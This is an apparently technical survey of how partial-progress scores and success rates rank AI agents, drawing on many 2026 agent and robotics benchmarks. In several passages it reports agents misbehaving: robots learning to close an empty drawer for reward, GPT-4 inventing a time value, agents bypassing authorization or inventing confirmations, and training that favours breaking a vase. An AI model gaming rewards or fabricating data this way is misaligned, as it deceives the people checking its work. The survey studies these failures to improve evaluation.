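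These formulas are exact for averages over many attempts. Applying the last one to a single attempt requires assuming that the chance of achieving the next subgoal doesn't depend on how the agent achieved the earlier ones. This is often false. For example, an agent that reaches the box with little time left is less likely to achieve the next subgoal.

The table applies the formulas to two agents in the grid world.

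| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chances for the key, door, box and mark | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Average count | 2.75 | 2.06 |
| Success rate | 4% | 44% |
| Chance of success from a count of 1 | 4.5% | 73% |
| Chance of success from a count of 3 | 5% | 90% |

Agent A has a higher average subgoal count than Agent B, but B succeeds ten times as often. A nearly always lifts the box but hardly ever puts it on the mark. B often fails to get the key, but usually finishes the task once it has it.

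The average can also mislead about which changes to an agent are worthwhile. If training doubles A's chance at the last subgoal to 0.10, its success rate doubles to 8.6%, but its average count rises only from 2.75 to 2.80. If training instead makes A always get the key, its success rate rises only to 4.5%, but its average count rises to 2.90.

Such reversals happen only when the agents fail at different subgoals. An agent that is at least as good as another at every subgoal has an average count and a success rate that are at least as high.

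Even when the individual chances are unknown, the average progress fraction $f$ limits the success rate $S$. Each success adds a full 1 to the average, so $S$ can't exceed $f$. Each failure adds at most $(n-1)/n$, which gives a lower limit:

$$1 - n(1 - f) \;\le\; S \;\le\; f$$

With four subgoals, an average progress of 95% means that at least 80% of attempts succeed. With 20 subgoals, the average could be 95% with no successes, because every attempt could stop at 19. For agent A, whose average progress is 69%, the success rate could be between 0% and 69%.

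### A test on web agents

The MiRA study by Wang and colleagues measured how well its generated subgoals predicted the final results of a web agent's attempts.

The researchers first tested how well achieving every subgoal predicted success. Precision was 0.79, meaning that 79% of the attempts that achieved every subgoal succeeded. Recall was 0.60, meaning that 60% of the successful attempts had achieved every subgoal. These figures would fit, for example, 48 attempts that achieved every subgoal, of which 38 succeeded and 10 failed, and another 25 that succeeded without achieving them all, for a total of 63 successes.

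The progress fraction did better at ranking attempts, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.84. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

They also report a Kendall's τ of 0.46 between the number of subgoals achieved and success. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of attempts that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. It is lower than the AUROC partly because the scales differ. An AUROC of 0.84 is equivalent to 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ties also lower τ, because many pairs of attempts have the same result and so don't count as agreement.

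The relationship may well be weaker elsewhere. The attempts came from an agent trained with MiRA, so its successes may follow the list of subgoals more closely than those of an agent never trained on subgoals. The researchers also used this validation to choose their prompt, so the final figures are probably somewhat better than they would be on new attempts.

The attempts also covered tasks of different difficulty, which can make a count look more informative than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds on every attempt at half of its tasks, and stops at the first subgoal on every attempt at the other half. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but only because the count separates easy tasks from hard ones. The count can't help anyone choose between two attempts at the same task.

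Finally, the validation used subgoal counts from whole attempts, and achieving the last subgoal is often nearly the same as succeeding. A count taken halfway through would probably predict success less well, but an agent would need that count to decide whether to continue or start again.

### Do progress and success rank agents the same way?

Several 2026 benchmarks report both measures, so their results show how often the two disagree. The largest comparison is in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, MemoryArena, splits each task into sessions, and later sessions depend on information from earlier ones. In a shopping task, the agent buys six products over six sessions, and each must be compatible with those already bought. The reasoning tasks follow the chain of intermediate results in a real mathematics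 or physics paper.

He and colleagues tested 13 agents, which make 78 pairs for each kind of task. Some of the agents used different language models, and others used the same model with different memory systems. For the pairs whose reported success rates differ, the table gives the number in which the agent with the higher success rate also had higher average progress.

| Tasks | Pairs with different success rates | Same order by progress | Opposite order | Equal progress |
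|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Web search | 76 | 64 | 5 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 74 | 56 | 15 | 3 |
| Physics | 72 | 64 | 6 | 2 |

Overall, progress gave the same order as success in 85% of these pairs and the opposite order in 10%. Some of the disagreements are probably due to chance, because the benchmark has only 40 mathematics problems and 20 physics problems. For example, the agent with the most progress in physics (0.68) solved 10 of the 20 problems, while another with less progress (0.63) solved 12.

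One reversal in web search has a clearer cause. An agent that looked up its past sessions with BM25, a standard keyword search method, had a success rate of 0.28 and an average progress of 0.09. Another agent, which used the MemoRAG memory system, had a lower success rate of 0.22 but a higher average progress of 0.21. The BM25 agent must have sometimes succeeded without achieving every subgoal, because otherwise its average progress would have been at least 0.28.

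An agent can succeed at some tasks without achieving every subgoal, because He and colleagues define success differently for different tasks. In shopping, the agent must get the whole set of products right. In web search and formal reasoning, only the answer to the final question counts. Each search question adds a condition to the ones before, and an agent can answer the last one correctly after getting earlier ones wrong. In the successful BM25 attempts, the agent must have answered at most about a third of the questions correctly on average ($0.09 / 0.28 \approx 0.32$). The earlier questions are therefore not landmarks, because an agent can succeed without answering them correctly.

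Other benchmarks have larger gaps between the two measures:

- KNOWS, which Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, describe, asks agents to find information on the web and turn it into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. It has 110 tasks with about 25 checks each.
- *MAGMA-Bench* tests robot missions of increasing length. Its most detailed results are for a small language model, Qwen3-4B, after training on similar missions.
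- *LOLPlay* (2026) tests agents in the video game League of Legends. Its development tasks involve building up a character, and its sustain tasks involve keeping it healthy and alive.
- Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents subgoals based on expert annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. They report how often an agent completed all the subgoals in a plan.

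| Tasks and agent | Success rate | Progress | What the progress figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and slides, Comet | 2.7% | 64.7% | Checks passed |
| Documents and slides, GPT-5.5 with screenshots | 0% | 46.7% | Checks passed |
| Documents and slides, Opus 4.7 with screenshots | 0% | 39.1% | Checks passed |
| Short robot missions | 72.7% | 80.4% | Subgoals completed |
| Medium robot missions | 39.3% | 66.6% | Subgoals completed |
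| Long robot missions | 32.4% | 52.7% | Subgoals completed |
| Very long robot missions | 30.0% | 53.4% | Subgoals completed |
| Extremely long robot missions | 21.9% | 37.2% | Subgoals completed |
| League of Legends, development | 23.5% | 55.5% | Subgoals achieved |
| League of Legends, sustain | 0% | 27.0% | Subgoals achieved |
| Live websites, GPT-5 nano | 36.4% | 38.5% | Whole plans completed |

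Between long and very long robot missions, average progress rises slightly while the success rate falls. Both changes are well within the margins of error, so this isn't evidence of a real reversal. The gap between the two measures also varies a lot. If every successful mission completed all its subgoals, failed attempts completed about 28% of theirs in short missions, 45% in medium ones and 20% in the longest. These figures come from subtracting the successes from the average:

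$$f_{\text{failed}} = \frac{f - S}{1 - S}$$

This number is easier to interpret than the overall average, which mixes the success rate with the progress of failed attempts. It is 67% for agent A and 14% for agent B. It shows that A's failures are usually near misses, unlike B's, but it doesn't show which agent is better.

The League of Legends results resemble agent A's. Agents met 25 of 36 checks for learning an ability to a given level and 52 of 108 for reaching a character level, but none of the 45 for killing an opposing player. An agent can therefore have a good average and still have no chance at a task that requires a kill.

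In Aghzal and colleagues' study, the task success rate (36.4%) and the plan completion rate (38.5%) are nearly equal because completing the whole plan is almost the same as completing the task. The human-written plans had about three subgoals on average. In the probability model, a 38.5% chance of completing three equally difficult subgoals means a chance of about 73% for each, so an agent that completes most subgoals still fails most tasks. With the same plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. Gemini also had the lowest subgoal and plan completion rates of the three models. The language model that judged the results agreed with the researchers on 41 of 50 subgoals and 43 of 50 final results, so the two-point difference between task success and plan completion means little.

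Across these benchmarks, an agent that makes much more progress than another usually also has a higher success rate. In MemoryArena's shopping tasks, the only two agents that completed more than 1% of the tasks had progress scores of 0.76 and 0.79, while the next highest score was 0.58. A difference of a few points is a much less reliable sign of which agent succeeds more often. The average progress is an even weaker guide to the success rate. An average near 55% went with success rates of 24% in one benchmark and 30% in another, while an average of 65% went with a success rate of 3%.

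### Choices that change the score

The same attempts can get quite different progress scores depending on rules such as how much each subgoal counts. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use a command line, weights all subgoals equally by default but gives the final goal a higher weight when needed. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, choose weights for each task. One of their tasks is to fix a program that makes too many database queries. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, preserving the data 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that achieves only the first two subgoals scores 0.60, compared with 0.50 under equal weights.

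The weights can change which agent scores higher. With equal weights, agent A scores 0.69 and agent B scores 0.52. If the last subgoal is worth 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.47. B scores higher whenever the last subgoal is worth more than about 0.48. Weighting the last subgoal heavily brings the score closer to the success rate but makes it less able to distinguish between failures. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, uses an intermediate weighting in its single-turn tasks, where the main decision and the required actions together are worth 50–60% of the score.

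Evaluators also choose how large a unit earns credit. Gill and colleagues group each task's checks into about six checkpoints and report three partial scores. The strictest is the share of checkpoints in which the agent passed every check. The second averages the partial credit earned on each checkpoint. The third is the share of all checks passed, so checkpoints with more checks count for more.

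| Agent | Checkpoints fully passed | Average within checkpoints | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text only | 20.6% | 41.9% | 38.0% |
| Opus 4.7 with screenshots | 16.7% | 42.5% | 39.1% |

GPT-5.5 leads on the strict score, and Opus leads narrowly on the other two. Gill and colleagues also show a slide deck by Comet, their best agent, that was practically unusable because its layout was a mess. The deck scored 0.54 and 0.59 on the two lenient measures but only 0.14 on the strict one, which in this case reflected much better whether the user got what they wanted.

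The ranking reverses even more clearly in MemoryArena's travel tasks. The agent plans a trip for a group, and each traveller's plan has to meet a list of constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced entirely correct plans for 6% of travellers and Gemini 3 Flash for 1%. But Gemini met a larger share of the constraints, 0.62 to Claude's 0.44. Gemini apparently got more details right but seldom got them all right in one plan.

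The list of subgoals can also differ between agents. In Aghzal and colleagues' study, human plans had about three subgoals, while GPT-5 nano's own plans in ordinary language had 5.5 for the same tasks. When agents tried again with a revised plan, they completed a larger share of their subgoals even though the new plans matched the human ones less well. Task success also rose, so the agents did improve, but an agent that writes its own list can also raise its score by writing easier subgoals. Comparisons between agents should therefore use the same list for all of them.

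Benchmarks also differ in whether they average an agent's attempts or take its best one. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) reports both, along with the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one attempt. The table gives results for two models on 37 tasks from ToolSandbox, a test of agents that use software tools. Each agent made eight attempts per task and talked to a simulated expert user.

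| Model | Average progress | Average of the best progress on each task | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.91 | 0.95 | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 95% |

GPT-4o mini made more progress in a typical attempt, but GPT-5 did better when only each model's best attempt counted. The probability model shows how this can happen. Agent A has the higher average for a single attempt, but its best count over eight independent attempts averages 3.30, compared with 3.98 for agent B. A keeps stopping at the same place, so extra attempts help it little. Although B often fails at the start, in eight attempts it almost always gets past the key at least once. The best of several attempts is a reasonable score if someone can recognise and use the successful one, but it is a poor guide to an agent that gets only one attempt.

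Chong and colleagues also score how early an agent makes progress, using the area under a curve of progress over the conversation. In one ToolSandbox task, Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 reached the same final progress in the same number of turns, but Mistral Nemo scored 0.88 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. Mistral Nemo used its tools first and asked questions later, while GPT-5 asked for clarification first. Early progress may be useful if a conversation is likely to be cut short, but scoring it can put an agent that first checks what the user wants at a disadvantage.

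The term "success" adds to the confusion because papers define it differently. *HeLM* (2026), a study of robots with memory, uses "success rate" for the share of subtasks completed and "strict" success rate for the share of whole tasks completed. The robots it uses for comparison partly succeed on most tasks, but their strict success rates are close to zero. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* counts a task as solved once its weighted score reaches a threshold. If that threshold is below 1, an attempt can count as a success with part of the task unfinished.

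### Lost progress and missed successes

An agent can also undo its own work, so its score depends on when progress is measured. Suppose an agent fills in three of a web form's four fields correctly, then reloads the page and loses them all. A subgoal count that never falls would give 0.75, the agent's best progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* checks only the files, outputs and test results that exist at the end, and that method would give 0.

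Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, recorded both. They reviewed GPT-5.5's attempts at the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, the benchmark from the MiRA study. They divided each task into conditions that a reviewer could check and marked which ones held after each action. Current progress fell when the agent left a correct page or overwrote a valid entry, and they separately recorded the highest level it had reached.

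In 40 failed attempts that used up all their actions, the best progress averaged 56%. Eight attempts reached at least 80%, but none reached 100% at any point, so no agent had finished the task and then undone it. Final progress is closer to task success because the task usually has to be complete at the end. Best progress shows the furthest the agent got, which is more useful for finding out what went wrong.

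The audit also found that many recorded failures were successes. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 with a limit of 15 or 25 actions, and with or without written guidance. In all four settings, the agent kept structured notes on its progress. The benchmark's program accepted 192 attempts. Human reviewers found another 47 successes among the rejected attempts, so the program had missed about one in five of the 239 confirmed successes. Often the agent had given a correct answer in an unexpected format, or had made the right change to a website but the final check didn't detect it.

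| Setting | Successes by the program | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guidance | 49 | 58 |
| 15 actions, guidance | 49 | 61 |
| 25 actions, no guidance | 43 | 57 |
| 25 actions, guidance | 51 | 63 |

Under the program's scoring, the agent without guidance did worse with a limit of 25 actions than with a limit of 15, but the difference nearly disappeared after review. Gan and colleagues warn against comparing the two limits directly, and each setting had only one attempt per task. The reviewers checked only rejected attempts, so they could correct missed successes but not wrongly accepted attempts. The true success rates may therefore be lower than the corrected ones.

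Errors in judging success can make a good subgoal list look like a poor predictor. If every attempt with a full count succeeded, but the scoring program missed one in five of those successes, the measured precision would be 0.80, almost the same as the 0.79 in the MiRA study. MiRA's apparent exceptions may still have been real failures, since a different agent made the attempts. But before concluding that an agent can achieve every subgoal and still fail, a researcher should check some of those failures by hand. Errors in detecting subgoals can also distort the comparison.

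### When nearly every attempt fails

The best argument for partial credit is that a success rate near zero doesn't distinguish weak agents from slightly better ones. Khanal and colleagues compare an agent that completes eight of a task's ten parts with an agent that completes one. Both fail, but the first is clearly more capable and may leave a person less work. Khanal and colleagues therefore use their weighted progress score as the main measure when hardly any attempts succeed.

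In KNOWS, all three models had a success rate of zero when they could read web pages only as text, but GPT-5.5 passed 38% of the checks, DeepSeek V4 Pro 26% and Opus 4.7 14%. With screenshots, Opus passed 39%. The success rate stayed at zero, so it would have hidden the differences between the models and the benefit of giving Opus screenshots.

Small success rates are also unreliable for ranking agents. Suppose one agent's true success rate is 1% and another's is 3%. On 110 tasks, they would average about one success and three, and the better agent would tie or lose in about one comparison out of five. Progress scores can use the thousands of checks in the benchmark, but checks within the same task often pass or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of separate tasks.

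Partial credit can also show which kinds of task get harder as they get longer. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from five minutes to over two hours. Between the shortest and longest groups, the average progress score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. In document processing, the time a task takes a person was evidently a poor guide to its difficulty for these models.

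A benchmark with ordered subgoals can report the share of attempts that reach each subgoal, rather than one average for partial progress. For agent A these shares are 95%, 90%, 86% and 4%, and for agent B they are 60%, 54%, 49% and 44%. Dividing each share by the one before gives the individual chances $p_j$, which show that A needs to improve at the last subgoal and B at the first. He and colleagues publish a similar curve, the share of tasks in which an agent gets the $k$-th part right. This share fell as $k$ increased for every method they tested.

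## How can an attempt achieve its subgoals and still fail the task?

In the MiRA study, about a fifth of the web agent's attempts that achieved every subgoal failed the task anyway. Some of these may have been scoring errors, but a real failure can also have a high subgoal count for several reasons. A detector may credit a late subgoal even though the agent skipped an earlier one. The agent may achieve a subgoal but end up in a position that makes the next one difficult or impossible. The list of subgoals may also leave out something the task requires.

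### Closing an empty drawer

To store an object in a drawer, a robot has to open the drawer, put the object in and close the drawer. If the robot closes the drawer with nothing inside, the final camera image looks much the same as after a success. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward based on such images can teach a robot to skip putting the object in.

A program that can read a simulator's state can avoid this by counting subgoals only in order. If the object never went into the drawer, the program would count "the drawer is open" but not "the drawer is closed", because "the object is inside" has to come first. This is harder with cameras alone because the closed drawer hides its contents, so the detector has to record whether the object went in.

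Chen and colleagues trained a model to estimate progress, from 0 to 1, from all the camera footage so far in an attempt. Successful demonstrations never show the drawer closing too early, so the researchers made artificial examples by cutting a demonstration into segments and swapping two neighbouring ones. Opening, placing and closing became opening, closing and placing. The progress labels stay the same up to the first misplaced segment and are zero from then on. Both versions contain the same footage, so the model has to use the order to tell them apart.

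The model also needs a memory, because the important event may have happened much earlier. It processes the video in stretches of up to 100 frames and passes a summary of each stretch to the next.

Once the robot starts learning by trial and error, it may find new ways to earn high scores without doing the task. The researchers therefore flag any failed attempt in which the score rose above 0.65. After three flagged attempts in a row at the same task, they adjust the model to score all three lower. The final result doesn't show where an attempt went wrong, so the adjustment lowers the score for opening the drawer as well as for closing it empty. Because the flagged attempts must be consecutive, a low-scoring failure after two of them restarts the count.

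The researchers trained the model on demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks and on videos of real robots, then tested it on 18 other simulated tasks. For each test task, the robot first imitated 20 demonstrations and then practised with the model's score as its reward. The table compares the results with those from imitation alone and from ReWiND, the progress model that SARM also outperformed.

| Tasks | Imitation only | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
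|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with a strict order | 8.2% | 23.6% | 37.8% |
| Nine with a flexible order | 7.4% | 21.6% | 25.9% |
| All 18 | 7.8% | 22.6% | 31.8% |

RoboLongR beat ReWiND, the best of the other methods, by 9.2 percentage points. The gain was more than three times as large on tasks with a strict order, such as the drawer, as on tasks like setting a table. This is consistent with the benefit coming from noticing skipped steps, but the two groups of tasks also require different movements.

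The researchers also trained a model with the same network and the same correction for repeated failures, but without the swapped segments. This model learned to predict the current stage, with a penalty whenever its estimate fell, which is close to a subgoal count that never goes down. It led to a success rate of only 20.1%.

To test separately whether the model's scores depend on order, Chen and colleagues swapped segments in copies of 180 new demonstrations. RoboLongR gave the correct version a higher average score in 90% of pairs, while ReWiND did so in 55%, which is little better than guessing. The visible jump where two segments meet might have caused the lower scores, so the researchers also replaced segments with matching ones from other demonstrations, which creates a jump but keeps the order. This lowered the average score by 0.05, compared with 0.40 for a swap, so the order seems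 to matter much more than the jump.

Removing the swapped segments from training reduced success from 31.8% to 24.3%, the largest loss from any single change. Success was 28.4% without the correction for repeated failures and 28.9% without the memory. On a real robot, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10. In the drawer task, RoboLongR succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 2.

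Training on the swapped segments can lower the score of an attempt that succeeds. If a robot closes the drawer too early, notices, opens it again and puts the object in, it has done the job, but the training examples push the score toward zero as soon as anything happens out of order. The same labels can also penalize a correct order that no demonstration used.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward can favour prolonging an unfinished attempt. The robot receives the score as a reward at every step, and the attempt ends without a bonus when the task succeeds. Suppose the score is 0.6 and the robot could finish in 10 steps. Even if each step scored the maximum of 1, finishing would yield a total reward of about 9.6 at their discount factor of 0.99. Waiting for 100 steps at 0.6 would yield about 38. This is another case of the repeated-reward problem, and the correction wouldn't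 catch it because 0.6 is below the threshold for flagging a failure. Cao and colleagues instead reward changes in Grana's progress estimate, so a robot receives no reward for waiting.

Grana also has its own rule for skipped steps. While the robot is still inserting a screw, the training label for every later subgoal is zero, even if the robot is already reaching for the drill. The total can still be too high if Grana misidentifies the current subgoal. In the model airplane example, if it picks the next subgoal, tightening the screw, when the screw is only half inserted, the total rises from 6.5/9 to 7/9 even if it estimates no progress on tightening.

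### Reaching a subgoal in the wrong position

In the grid world, the agent has to put the key down before it can lift the box, and the list of subgoals doesn't specify where. Suppose each square can hold only one object, and the agent drops the key on the mark. Its count still rises to 3 when it lifts the box. But it then has to put the box down somewhere else, move the key and lift the box again, and it may run out of time.

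*Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (Chenu, Serris and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a simulated car in a maze. The car moves at a constant speed and the agent only steers. Each subgoal is only a position, so the car can reach it facing any direction, including straight at a wall it no longer has room to avoid.

Many methods make this more likely because they treat each subgoal as a separate task that ends when the agent reaches it. The agent then learns to reach each subgoal as quickly as possible. Suppose the car can reach the first subgoal in 5 steps facing the wall, or in 7 steps facing the right way, and each subgoal earns 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the quick route is worth $0.9^4 = 0.66$ and the slower one $0.9^6 = 0.53$, so the agent learns the quick one. BEACON may have done poorly on household chores without its whole-task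 comparison for a similar reason.

Chenu and colleagues let the attempt continue after each subgoal. In their method, DCIL-II, the value of an action that achieves subgoal $i$ is

$$1 + \gamma V(s', i+1)$$

where $s'$ is the state in which the agent arrives and $V(s', i+1)$ is the value of pursuing the next subgoal from there. If the car faces the wall, this second value is zero. If it faces the right way and reaches the next subgoal 10 steps later, the slower route is worth $0.53 \times (1 + 0.9^{10}) = 0.72$, which is more than 0.66. The agent now prefers to take the turn properly.

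The discount factor limits how far ahead this works. If the only remaining subgoal were 20 steps away, the slower route would be worth just 0.60, and the agent would go back to hitting the wall.

As with potential-based shaping, the agent's input has to include the number of the current subgoal. When the car misses its target, the algorithm can still learn from the attempt by treating the place the car reached as if it had been the target, an existing technique called hindsight experience replay. DCIL-II extends this technique so that it trains the car to prepare for the next real subgoal even when the current target is artificial.

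The researchers extracted subgoals from a single demonstration by cutting it into pieces of equal length. In one test, a simulated humanoid lying on its back learned to stand up by moving its torso through 12 positions, which took about 253,000 training steps. A simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, learned to cover 15 metres by moving its pelvis through 19 positions, which took about 707,000. Cassie's feet moved quite differently from those in the demonstration, which was possible because the subgoals specified only the position of the pelvis.

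In the maze and in a simulated grasping task, DCIL-II learned faster than a version in which each subgoal ended the task. But it relies on starting many practice attempts from states in the demonstration, where the robot is already well placed for the next subgoal. A simulator can reset to those states instantly, while a real robot would need a way to return to them.

DCIL-II learns one fixed sequence. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025), in *A tale of two goals*, studied agents that have to reach many different destinations, with a planner supplying the subgoals for each. They compared four agents, which received different information about where to go:

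- the final goal only
- the next subgoal only
- the next subgoal and the final goal
- the next two subgoals

In one task, the car drives down a hallway and has to turn off to one of five destinations. The agent that saw only the next subgoal reached 20% of them. In a typical failure, its value estimate rose toward 1 as it approached the second subgoal, then dropped to 0 when it arrived too late to turn. The agent that saw only the final goal reached slightly more than half. The other two agents reached all five.

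An agent that sees only the next subgoal can also waste time without failing. In a second task, the four agents each moved a cart while balancing a pole on it. All four usually reached the goal, but the one that saw only the next subgoal was slower because it braked before each subgoal, as if it had to stop there. In a maze with a rolling ball, it went too fast and bounced off the walls.

The agent that saw the next two subgoals did best overall. The agent that saw the final goal had the better objective in theory, because it earned rewards for the whole sequence, but it learned more slowly and its value estimates covered only the next two or three subgoals. Serris and colleagues warn that two subgoals may not be enough in harder tasks. The car could arrive in a good position for the next subgoal but a bad one for the subgoal after that.

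### Dead ends

The worst position for an agent is a dead end, a state from which it can no longer complete the task. An agent can enter one by achieving a subgoal that every solution includes.

This is why, according to Chan and colleagues, a planner that pursues landmarks one at a time can miss a solution that exists. Several states may satisfy the same landmark, and the nearest one may be a dead end. If Hoffmann and colleagues' planner couldn't reach the chosen landmark, it ignored the landmarks and planned directly for the final goal. This doesn't help if the goal is already unreachable.

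In the Triangle Tireworld problem, a car has to cross a network of one-way roads. Each move has a 50% chance of causing a flat tyre, and only some junctions have a spare. One route is safe all the way. The planner's landmarks are sets of junctions, such as "the car is at 7, 10 or 13", and every route to the destination passes through at least one junction in each set. The quickest way to achieve the first landmark is to leave the safe route, and the count rises by one whichever way the car goes.

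The landmarks contain no information about this risk because the planner finds them in a simplified problem, where it treats each possible result of an action as a separate action it can choose. In that problem, it can always choose the result in which the car doesn't get a flat tyre. Chan and colleagues prove that any landmark of the simplified problem is also a landmark of the original, so the list of landmarks is still correct.

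LAMP, their planner, weighs the next landmark against the final goal by giving each action $a$ in state $s$ the score

$$\alpha\, Q_\varphi(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\, Q_g(s,a)$$

where $Q_\varphi$ estimates how useful the action is for reaching the next landmark and $Q_g$ how useful it is for reaching the final goal. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, which ignores the landmark, to 1, which ignores the goal. In their example, a shortcut to the landmark has estimates of 1 for the landmark and 1/8 for the goal. A detour has 1/2 and 1/4. With equal weights, the shortcut scores 0.56 and the detour 0.38. The planner picks the detour only if $\alpha$ is below 1/5.

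The next table gives success rates in three problems with dead ends. In Exploding Blocksworld, a block can explode when the agent puts it down. Tireworld is a less risky version of the car problem. The researchers ran each setting 75 times.

| Problem | Simulations before each action | Goal only | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | Landmark only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld | 5 | 1% | 11% | 5% | 8% |
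| Exploding Blocksworld | 5,000 | 48% | 53% | 60% | 16% |
| Tireworld | 5 | 37% | 71% | 64% | 60% |
| Tireworld | 5,000 | 92% | 97% | 97% | 87% |
| Triangle Tireworld | 5 | 71% | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Triangle Tireworld | 5,000 | 100% | 47% | 33% | 19% |

In Exploding Blocksworld with 5,000 simulations, an equal mix did better than either extreme. In Triangle Tireworld, any weight on the landmarks was harmful, even with 5,000 simulations. A planner that considers only the next landmark can use extra simulations to reach it more efficiently, but going there still takes the planner off the safe route.

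In other tests by Chan and colleagues, landmarks significantly improved the results in 25 of 29 problems without dead ends, but in only 11 of 29 problems with dead ends. The researchers don't offer a way to choose the best weight in advance, but they suggest that future planners detect dead ends directly.

### Requirements missing from the list

An agent can also achieve every subgoal, in the right order and without getting stuck, and still do something the user didn't want. Suppose there is a vase between the door and the box in the grid world. The agent can knock it over and finish at step 40, or walk around it and finish at step 44. Both attempts have a count of 4. The environment's reward doesn't depend on the vase either. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first attempt earns 0.68 and the second 0.65, so training favours breaking the vase.

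Adding "the vase is intact" as a fifth entry would penalize breaking the vase, but it would also give a point to an agent that does nothing, because the vase starts intact. An agent that completes the job but breaks the vase would get 4 out of 5, the same as one that leaves the vase alone and does everything except put the box on the mark.

A better remedy is to treat the broken vase as a veto. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, call events that must not happen "minefields". If an attempt triggers one, its whole score is zero:

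$$\text{score} = \text{score for subgoals} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if no forbidden event occurred} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Attempt | Original list | Vase as a fifth entry | Vase as a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| It lifts the box, and the vase is intact | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| It finishes but breaks the vase | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| It finishes, and the vase is intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |

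Lu and colleagues mainly use vetoes for tasks that are impossible with the tools provided. In one such task, the agent needs the current time but has no way to get it. An agent that calls the tool for calculating the difference between two times must have made up one of them. GPT-4 did this and scored zero. Scoring by subgoals alone could have given it credit for using the right tool.

The veto discards information, since an agent that breaks the vase on its way to finishing gets the same score as one that never moves. This may be right for deciding whether to use an agent, but in training it would bring back the original problem that all failures look alike. One could report the subgoal count and the forbidden events separately.

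Forbidden events can also be a reason to stop an attempt early. *DynSTEER* (2026) describes a system that monitors agents and ends runs that look hopeless. Forbidden events accounted for 58% of the runs it stopped on ToolSandbox and 25% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Two thirds of the stopped runs on SWE-bench Pro had stalled.

In office and customer service work, many of the missing requirements are about procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes agents that bypass an authorization step, invent a confirmation or tell a customer the wrong policy. A benchmark that checks only the final state scores these agents the same as ones that followed the rules. The paper calls such results corrupt successes. It proposes checking separately whether the agent complied with policy and based its statements on real data, and rejecting any attempt that fails these checks, even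 if it completed the task.

All these remedies depend on someone thinking of the requirement first. Nobody would list the vase unless they had noticed it or seen an agent break it.

### When the list misses a valid route

Counting subgoals can also give a successful attempt too low a score. An agent that gets into the second room through a hole in the wall can complete the task with a count of 2 out of 4. This may be common, since only 60% of the successful attempts in the MiRA study achieved every subgoal.

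Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns against checking that an agent followed a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't foresee. It recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, and giving partial credit for tasks with several parts.

One way to combine success with the subgoal count is to give every success a score of 1 and use the count only for failures. The agent that went through the hole then gets the full score. But if it lifts the box and runs out of time, its count is 1, while an agent that got no further than opening the door has a count of 2. If subgoals count only when achieved in order, the agent that lifted the box gets 0. This rule correctly gives no credit for closing an empty drawer, but it also gives none for a legitimate shortcut. To distinguish these cases,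 whoever writes the list has to know which subgoals are necessary.

A partial order helps if the routes differ only in sequence. In one ToolSandbox task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent has to turn on the service and look up the contact, in either order, before it sends the message. The scoring program tries every match between the agent's actions and the subgoals that respects these constraints, and keeps the best one. But looking up the contact is one of the four subgoals, so if an agent got the number by asking the user instead, it could score at most 0.75, even if it sent the right message.

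A language model can judge unfamiliar routes more flexibly. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) instructs its judge to look for real defects in a plan, such as a missing prerequisite, and not to penalize a plan just for differing from the reference solution. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human reviewers on 50 of 54 correct plans that took a different route, about the same as its 92% agreement rate on all plans. But the choice of judge matters, because the weakest of the five models tested agreed with people on only 75% of all plans.

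Sometimes people can disagree about whether an unexpected route is valid. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the user than the expected one. The airline might disagree, and could add the loophole to its list of forbidden events. The benchmark's list couldn't be used to decide whether the solution was valid, because its author hadn't thought of the loophole.

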